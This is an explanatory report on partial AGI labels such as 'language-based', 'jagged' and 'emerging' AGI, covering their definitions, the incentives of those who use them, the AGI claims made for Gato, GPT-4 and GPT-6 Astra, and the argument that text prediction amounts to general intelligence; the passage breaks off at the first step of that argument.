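# Partial AGI labels: what "language-based AGI" and similar terms claim, and whether they mislead

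## What does it mean to call a system partly AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and journalists disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. They usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which can do only one task or a small set of tasks, however well. Chess programs and the software that reads number plates at toll bridges are examples of narrow AI.

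Most current debate about AGI concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers first train an LLM to predict text. Many LLMs now also handle images and sound and use software tools, so the name fits their original training better than their current abilities. Text, images, sound and physical movement are modalities, meaning kinds of input or output.

As LLMs improved, people started to put qualifiers in front of "AGI". "Language-based AGI" has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a system is generally intelligent within tasks that people can pose and answer in language. Other examples are "emerging", "minimal" and "jagged" AGI, and terms such as "medical superintelligence", which restrict a stronger claim to one field. These are all partial AGI labels, because they apply "AGI" or "superintelligence" with a limit attached. The limit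 is usually easier to understand than "AGI" or "superintelligence" itself.

### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use of the term, in the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious.

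In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". He did not know of Gubrud's paper, and the phrase had not spread from it. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, gives 2001.

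The editors wanted a term that contrasted with the AI of the day. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to the people who built systems like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. So "general" was a compliment as well as a description from early on, and it is still both when someone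 uses it in a partial label.

Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. If that is right, every AGI will be partial, and "partial AGI" is not a contradiction. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. On her view, the qualifier would be the only informative part of a label like "language-based AGI".

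### Four definitions in use

OpenAI wrote its definition into its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The yardstick is paid work, and the system has to beat people at it, not just match them. Nothing in the wording excludes physical jobs. Roofers, cooks and surgeons all count towards the total, so a system that lives behind a screen would have to make up the difference elsewhere. (The company has since moved the term into the background. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.)

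Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses "AGI" for AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI*. The word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as roofing. The encyclopedia definition that opened this section also excludes it, but "most or all" is looser than "nearly all". A system that equals people at two-thirds of cognitive tasks might meet the encyclopedia's definition but would not meet Hinton's.

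Earlier ideas of general machine intelligence included physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and Gubrud's definition covered factories and aircraft. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world because machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The term "AGI" alone therefore already implies much of the limit that "language-based" makes explicit, though a listener who still has Minsky's machine in mind will not know that.

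Legg later took a different approach with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts and receives feedback. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to consensus. Because their definition does not mention humans or set a threshold, it is good for ranking systems but cannot determine whether a system is AGI.

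People can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to one claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric testing or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing labor. A single author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show what the same exercise would find for the systems of late 2026.

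### Generality and performance

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. A system can be high in one and low in the other. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else, so it has superhuman performance and hardly any generality. An early LLM was much more general, since it would attempt a sonnet, a translation, a contract clause or a bit of code, but it did most of them badly.

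Legg and Hutter's formal measure shows what happens when one number has to carry both. They write the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ (a game, a puzzle, a job) whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

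Put Deep Blue into the formula. Its V for chess is very high, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so gets a small weight, and everywhere else Deep Blue collects next to nothing. Its total is very low. Now take a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up simple regularities almost anywhere, and Legg and Hutter conclude that it outranks Deep Blue. That is a sensible result for a measure of *general* intelligence. It is an odd one for somebody who needs a chess engine, and the weights are a choice that such a person need not share. (Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because K is not computable.)

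It is more useful to separate capability from generality, as José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do in a 2021 definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists this definition among many others. In the definition, capability is how far up the scale of difficulty an agent gets on average. Generality concerns how the tasks it can solve are distributed, and an agent is fully general only if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty. A system that could do everything a ten-year-old can do, and nothing harder, would be fully general but not very capable.

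Even then, "general" is ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of modalities, and the difference between being able to learn any task and being able to perform many fixed ones. That last difference matters a good deal for LLMs. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, classed the models of mid-2023 as narrow, arguing that their scope, though broader than any one person's, was limited to the tasks exemplified on the internet. Someone who judged generality by the number of tasks would have called the same models general. Generality also comes in degrees. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five levels, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026) they criticize Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale for offering only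 "narrow" and "general".

### What the labels limit

Some partial labels limit the modality a system works in, while others limit its field, its level of ability or how even its abilities are. An invented system for each makes the differences easier to see.

**Modality.** "Language-based AGI" would be a fair name for a system that takes in and produces text and handles any written desk task, from tax questions to condolence letters, about as well as a competent professional. The label indicates the range of tasks the system can do and roughly where that range ends. It doesn't indicate how well the system does them, since the same label would fit a system that did all those tasks only as well as a new trainee. The boundary is also blurry, because writing instructions for a physical job, such as replacing a boiler valve, is still a language task. "Physical" or "embodied" AGI refers to a general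 ability to perceive and act in the physical world, usually through a robot. A robot that could cook, clean and make repairs in any house might qualify even if it couldn't help with a tax return.

**Field.** Suppose a system diagnoses patients from written case histories more accurately than the best specialists, and its maker calls it a medical superintelligence. The label names the field and claims a very high level of performance, but omits how much of the field the system covers. Medicine also includes surgery and breaking bad news to patients. Similarly, "mathematical superintelligence" leaves unclear whether a system can only solve set problems or can also choose which ones are worth solving. Both labels also conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Restricted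 to one domain, the term just means narrow AI with very high performance, and would apply even to a pocket calculator in arithmetic.

Some partial AGI labels name a level of performance. An assistant that will attempt nearly any cognitive task and does most of them about as well as an untrained adult is "emerging AGI" on the "Levels of AGI" scale. Legg's "minimal AGI" is AI that does the cognitive tasks most people can do. These labels convey breadth and a rough standard of performance, but not which tasks a system does unusually well. If the assistant also wrote software better than most programmers, it would still be "emerging" as long as the rest of its work stayed at the untrained level. The word "emerging" also hints that further progress is coming, which no test of present ability can establish.

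**Evenness.** A hypothetical AI legal assistant might draft a patent claim that no attorney could fault, then miscount the drawings that go with it. "Jagged AGI", a term from the management professor Ethan Mollick, suits this mixture of superhuman and unreliable work. A law firm that reads the label can expect gaps, but to find out where they are it would need a capability profile, which scores each ability separately. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, each scored against a sample of adults. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. On Hernández-Orallo's definition, the patent drafter is less general than a system with the skills of a ten-year-old, because it fails at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. Whether "jagged" merely qualifies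 the claim that a system is AGI or partly withdraws it therefore depends on which account of generality one accepts.

### Three ways to mislead

The simplest way a label can be wrong is by failing its own definition. If the maker of the diagnostic system defines "medical superintelligence" as beating the best specialists, and the specialists do better in a fair trial, then the system isn't one. This kind of error is easy to show when the definition is precise, but often it isn't. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. No trial can refute the claim until the seller specifies these.

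A label can also be true and still lead people to a false conclusion. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, an essay on redefining such terms, gives the example of "sentience". If scientists adopt a reasonable technical definition and a robot meets it by recognizing itself in a mirror, people who never heard of the new definition will conclude that the robot has what *they* mean by sentience. Similarly, someone who hears "language-based AGI" may notice only "AGI" and assume that the system can drive a car, or that it is as dependable as a person of similar fluency. Test scores encourage the same mistake because, as Mitchell points out, a machine that scores well on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. Showing that a label misleads in this way requires evidence about how listeners interpret it, which tests of the system don't provide.

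The third fault is that a label can make a system sound less capable or less consequential than it is. "Weak AI" did this to Deep Blue. "Only language-based" could do it to a system that drafts laws, writes software and advises patients, all of which people do largely in words. Hinton thinks something similar has happened to the whole idea of AGI. He told O'Brien in 2024 that twenty years earlier people would have accepted systems like GPT-4 as having general intelligence comparable to that of humans, "but now that AI can do that, people want to change the test." One could fairly reply that changing the test was a correction, because answering questions sensibly was a good sign of general intelligence only while no machine could do it. But even if the stricter test is justified, the systems that fail it are no less consequential.

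The label "emerging AGI" can both overstate and understate what a system can do. An investor who focuses on "AGI" may pay for abilities the system lacks, while a legislator who focuses on "emerging" may delay rules for the abilities it has.

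## Who has used these labels, and what did they stand to gain?

Since 2022, several major AI releases have been followed by claims that AGI has arrived or soon will. Most people who made these claims had a stake in the answer, as did many who objected. Few of the claims included a testable definition of AGI.

### From Gato to o3

In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, published *A Generalist Agent*, which described Gato, a single neural network with about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers turned words, pictures, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into one kind of sequence, then trained the network to predict what came next. Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, stack blocks with a real arm and hold a conversation, though its replies were often shallow or wrong. It scored at least half as well as an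 expert on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

The developers called Gato a generalist agent, not AGI. A dispute started when The Next Web ran an opinion piece arguing that Gato gave reason to doubt humans would ever achieve AGI. Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, answered on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale, meaning bigger, safer and faster models with better memory. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, replied that scaling had not made these systems reliable, and pointed to Gato's muddled captions for simple photographs. De Freitas was forecasting where a method would lead, so no test of Gato could have settled the argument. Gato did show that one network could handle many modalities, though it was mediocre in most of them.

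Ten months later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they had tested. They wrote that it was reasonable to see GPT-4 as an early form of AGI, though one that was "still incomplete". Kahn (2026) quotes this line in a history of the term in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Bubeck and colleagues took their definition from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience.

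Bubeck's team then gave GPT-4 tasks that they thought it could not have memorized. It wrote code that drew a recognizable unicorn, explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and did well on mock interview questions for programming jobs. The team also found that GPT-4 failed at some tasks, mainly in planning, because it produced its answer one word at a time and could not go back to fix an early mistake. Planning was part of the definition they had adopted, so by calling GPT-4 "still incomplete" they conceded that it did not fully meet that definition.

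Critics accused Microsoft of hyping GPT-4 for commercial reasons. The company did have a large financial interest in the model, having just agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were co-opting the research-paper format for publicity. Outsiders also could not repeat the experiments or check how new the tasks were to GPT-4, because they had no access to the version Microsoft had tested and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data.

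The economist Tyler Cowen, who had no model to sell, wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" on the blog Marginal Revolution on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. He gave no definition, but told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. A year earlier, in a post about Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (linked and excerpted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), he had doubted that AGI was well defined and observed that a system unable to dribble a basketball "with smarts" was not general. O3 could not dribble either, so his standard had changed along with the technology. Within days, Ethan Mollick responded with the term "jagged AGI", which kept "AGI" but added a warning.

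### The billion-dollar company

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed an unusual test for AGI, in which an AI would have to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. He wondered whether that was five or twenty years away. "I think it's now," said Huang. "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must keep that value forever.

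The test is too narrow, as Kahn notes, because a successful business may not need the whole range of human cognitive skills. It is also too hard to be a good measure of whether a machine matches people, since nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail it. Huang did not name a company that had passed. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) building another Nvidia at "zero percent". Taken as a whole, the exchange made a modest claim about a possible viral hit, but people who hadn't heard it got "We've achieved AGI" from the headlines.

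### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model and reported results in computer use, software, science and professional work. The post never called Astra AGI, and used the term only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

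Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the AGI claim in a briefing for reporters. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said that people might later date the creation of AGI to roughly this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." He hedged several times before ending with "Welcome to the AGI era." In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he leaves readers to decide for themselves, then adds, "I think we're there." NDTV's version of that opinion begins with "For me personally". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that Siegler reproduces.

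Brockman had been even vaguer in a longer conversation before the launch, published as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "we're into the AGI era now" but could not say which model had begun it. It might have been the previous one, Astra or the next, and somewhere among them OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize, but the concept had turned out "blurry" because people bring their own definitions. The closest he came to a criterion was a system that learns from its users and adapts to what they need. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its internal weights or by writing notes to itself.

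A claim that an era has begun is much harder to refute than a claim that a threshold has been crossed. Bauschard (2026) compares Brockman's remark to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones do now (*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). That is a fair reading, and Brockman may well be right in that sense. But such a claim can only be confirmed in hindsight, so a customer learns very little from it about what Astra can do today.

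Brockman did tie the claim to one ability, computer use, in which the model works a computer through its screen as a person would. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he saw this ability as a possible start of the AGI era. This fits his April statement in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI has not used the phrase "language-based AGI" for Astra, but it is betting that a system built on language can do everything a person does at a screen.

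The launch post doesn't show whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of practical work. The previous OpenAI model scored 53.6% and 18.1%, but neither set of figures is a comparison with human workers. OpenAI has a test that compares a model's work with that of professionals in dozens of occupations, GDPval, but the results tables don't include it. Reporters also gave different versions of the definition. The Next Web described it as systems generally smarter than humans, while Forlini wrote of all economically valuable work, not most.

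The most impressive result at the launch was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with OpenAI's own harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test. Forlini reports that it got 66% with the standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings to reflect real-world use and did not aim them at this test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers saw heavy optimization instead of general intelligence. Even 66% is far above the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored, so the progress was real with either harness. But one puzzle benchmark can't establish that a system outperforms people at most paid work.

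### "AGI has arrived"

Huang joined in three days later, on September 6, with a post on X that began "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and said OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. An earlier version that he deleted had said 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) sets the post beside a same-day call from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

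Huang's post didn't define AGI and no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, asked the analyst Gil Luria whether Astra could build such a company. Luria said it could in theory, but until somebody produces such a business "it's a hypothetical."

Marcus replied within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, nearly all of which depends on companies continuing to buy computing power for AI. Nvidia also owns stakes in some of its customers. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026),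 held on August 26, Huang said that Nvidia had invested in several AI labs and that the only regret was not having invested more and sooner.

On that same call, an analyst asked how AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's products. Huang expected demand to accelerate, then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", while calling such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". "AGI for many tasks" is a strange partial label because it drops the requirement that the intelligence be general. Eleven days later, Huang made the claim without the qualifier "for many tasks".

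Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, so if the post was meant to lift them, it didn't work. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% that day. Luria said investors were responding to Astra by buying the companies most exposed to OpenAI, and that Nvidia had grown too large for such news to move its shares. A one-day price change is weak evidence about AGI.

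### Verdicts in between

Some commentators wanted to acknowledge Astra's abilities without accepting Huang's conclusion. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, settled on "Proto-AGI" the day after the launch. Bauschard credited Astra with being able to operate a computer, learn quickly and keep reasoning through long tasks, but found no public evidence that it had robust human-level ability across the range of real life, was capable of open-ended invention, or could outperform people at most paid work. The label is useful mainly because Bauschard gave these reasons with it. On its own, "proto" means little more than "before", and it implies that Astra is an early form of AGI rather than a different kind of thing. Bauschard was due to speak the following week on preparing students for the AGI era, so concluding that nothing important had happened would have been awkward.

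Forrester, a research and advisory firm, qualified the term differently, saying that AGI is here but "just barely competent". It accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI based on the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but in September he turned to ten requirements from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. One is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which almost no well-educated adult can do, so Forrester has a point there. Other requirements are fairer. According to Roytburg, they include laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, which many teenagers can do.

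### The clause that gave AGI a price

Until 2026, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have had legal consequences. Kahn explains that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for commercializing whatever the lab developed short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI described the same arrangement on its website, saying that Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want no declaration at all.

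The best-known version of the test is financial. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies' 2023 contract defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The companies did not mention that figure when they announced the 2023 investment. It makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because a narrow program that discovered profitable drugs could pass, while a general system that its owner gave away would fail. It works better as a contract term, since accountants can measure profit and nobody has an agreed way to measure generality. OpenAI was also far from meeting the threshold. In 2025 it reportedly took in $13 billion of revenue and still burned through $8 billion in cash.

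On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The companies' joint statement did not give the panel's criteria. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that point or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, so Microsoft had less to lose from a declaration than before.

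The companies removed the trigger six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026, that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the term AGI. The Decoder reported that the clause was gone, and Brockman confirmed to reporters at the Astra briefing that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

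By September, then, Brockman could say "I think we're there" without starting an argument over Microsoft's license. Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it. OpenAI did have something to market, since the Financial Times placed the launch ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A more charitable explanation, which could be true as well, is that the old contract had discouraged OpenAI's executives from saying what they believed and the new one let them speak.

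### Executives who backed away from the term

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His preferred benchmark was economic growth of 10% a year. Microsoft then stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI, so Nadella had an interest in dismissing such announcements.

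The growth test is still useful because it doesn't depend on anybody's press release. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If investors believed the labs' talk of 10% growth, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited work by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen around major model releases. This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but weaker evidence about what Astra can do, since businesses may take years to use a very capable system well. Cowen made the same point about o3.

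In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was confident OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI in the traditional sense. Around the same time, Kahn reports, he told Bloomberg that AGI "has become a very sloppy term". In August 2025 he told CNBC that the term was not very useful because people define it differently. The two positions are compatible, but they help OpenAI on different occasions. A promise of AGI attracts investors and staff, and a vague definition makes it hard to say that the company has missed its target.

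Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoided the term AGI in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found it imprecise and too burdened with science-fiction baggage. He preferred "powerful AI", which he defined as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer. It would have no body, though it could direct robots and laboratory equipment. His definition includes the limit on modality, which readers would have to guess from a label alone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in early 2026 that the concept of AGI might be outdated, since models already surpassed people in some respects and fell well short in others. Avoiding the term also means that Anthropic doesn't have to concede a milestone to OpenAI.

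### What critics and rivals gain

Marcus has a bet that depends on a demanding interpretation of AGI and a reputation built on skepticism. Google DeepMind proposes that an AGI should match the median adult in all ten of its cognitive faculties, which makes it difficult for a rival to claim AGI with a model that excels at only some of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, needs problems that AI can't yet solve. After Astra's result, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop named invention as the major remaining gap and said that ARC-AGI-4 would focus on it, according to Bauschard.

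Researchers who favor other approaches to AI also have an interest. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Ben Goertzel, whose SingularityNET Foundation pursues its own route to AGI. Goertzel found that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do unaided, and that it lacked a creative spark. AGI in its original sense only has to match people, so this criticism is less damaging than it sounds. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Many definitions of AGI don't require such efficient learning.

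An employer's interest doesn't reliably predict what someone will say. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which competes with OpenAI and would seem to benefit from a high bar for AGI. Yet he told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, several years before Astra, and he and Peter Norvig had argued the same in 2023.

An incentive also doesn't show that a claim is false. Huang had the same job and investments when claiming on August 26 that AGI existed "for many tasks" and when claiming on September 6, without qualification, that it had "arrived". The first statement is easier to defend because it claims less. To assess the second, one would have to test Astra against Huang's definition of AGI, which the post left out.

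## What does the claim of language-based AGI say, and is the argument sound?

"Language-based AGI" has no standard definition, and the people who come closest to defending the idea, such as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, don't use the phrase. The word "based" can mean either that a system's abilities are limited to language or that they developed from it, so anyone who wants to test the claim first has to settle what it means.

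### Three readings

Taken most literally, "language-based" means that the system works only through text. This describes an interface and doesn't set a standard of ability. It was true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but the leading models now also take in images and sound and can operate a computer. In this sense the label is out of date, whether or not those models are AGI.

A more ambitious reading, the human-level reading, is that the system matches people on tasks they can do in text. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, claimed something close to this for the best models of 2023. It said they performed competently at almost any "information task" people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. In the introduction to his later book *What Is Intelligence?*, which Antikythera publishes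 online, Agüera y Arcas drew the boundary at tasks people can do with a keyboard. That includes any job you could do from a laptop at home during the pandemic, but not walking the dog or folding laundry. The human-level reading is an empirical claim, and a long enough list of failures at keyboard tasks would refute it.

The strongest reading of "language-based AGI" is that mastering language is enough for general intelligence. "Language-based" then describes how a system became general and doesn't limit what it can do. Agüera y Arcas leans toward this reading when he tells Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two of the firmest skeptics about AGI, also think that mastering language would be enough, but they think no machine will ever do it.

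An exchange in July 2026 shows how easily people talk past each other about language-based AGI. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, claimed AGI for most problems "solved on paper", which is roughly the human-level reading. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered by pointing to robots, cars and continuous data, such as video, which doesn't come in separate symbols as words do. These aren't counterexamples to Wilson's claim, because they fall outside the problems people solve on paper. They are reasons not to call a system AGI if it can only solve problems on paper. They also count against the sufficiency reading, because if mastering language were enough, a system that had mastered it should be able to drive competently.

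### "AI-complete" and "AGI-complete"

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it properly would mean solving the whole of AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, a family of hard computational problems where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others. From 2015, Agüera y Arcas's team at Google built the software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. He recalls in the book that everybody considered text prediction AI-complete, which at the time implied that the suggestions would stay mediocre forever.

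His examples show why. Finishing the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is" requires the mountain's height (5,895 meters), the thickness of an American penny (1.52 millimeters) and a division, which gives about 3.9 million. Another sentence is about a shipping container that holds 436 twelve-packs or 240 24-packs, and the ending must name the better choice. That takes two multiplications, which give 5,232 and 5,760 cans, and the common sense that a shipper wants to fit in more cans. In a third, Jen's dog has died and she hasn't gone outside for days. To guess what her friends decided to do, the reader must consider what they think she is feeling. Agüera y Arcas imagines giving each sentence five plausible endings, so that a guesser would score 20%. A tester could put almost any written exam into this form, so this seemingly narrow task would include every task that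 people do at a keyboard.

Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, gave a more mathematical version of the same thought. Developers train a language model to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts real text. On average,

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where P is the true distribution of human text and Q is the model's estimate of it. H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D measures how far the model's estimate is from the truth, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly. A model with D = 0 would write text that nobody could tell from a person's. In Gao's rough picture, stringing likely words together gets a model halfway there, grammar covers half of the remaining distance, staying on topic half of what is left after that, and logical consistency half again. Once a model has made the easy gains, it can improve only by representing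 the world better. "Predicting text is equivalent to AI," Gao concluded, while denying that GPT-3 was AGI and admitting that nobody knew how close to the limit a model would have to get.

The argument is about perfect prediction, and every real model is imperfect. The loss is also an average. Suppose one sentence in ten thousand depends on whether two drugs are safe together. If a model gets every such sentence wrong, its loss will barely rise, but it would be useless to a pharmacist. Agüera y Arcas makes a related point about phone keyboards, where easy predictions like the word after "Humpty" are so common that even a poor model saves people time. And even a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes. So the difficulty of text prediction explains why a good model might be intelligent, but it can't establish that any particular model is.

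In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas called language an "AGI-complete" task. As Musser explains it, this means that a system that masters language gains a broader capacity. The earlier term, "AI-complete", described how hard prediction is. In people, reasoning can survive the loss of language, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

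He also concedes that nobody expected training a good text predictor to produce a real AI, although researchers thought a real AI would be good at predicting text. He changed his mind in 2021 after late-night conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he recalls that LaMDA and its predecessor could write a short working function that was not in their training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept he had just made up. They did all this badly by today's standards, but he was impressed that they could do it at all.

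### The argument in steps

The case that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made in 2023, and that Agüera y Arcas restated after the release of GPT-6 Astra, comes to this:

1. To predict text well, a model has to acquire a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.
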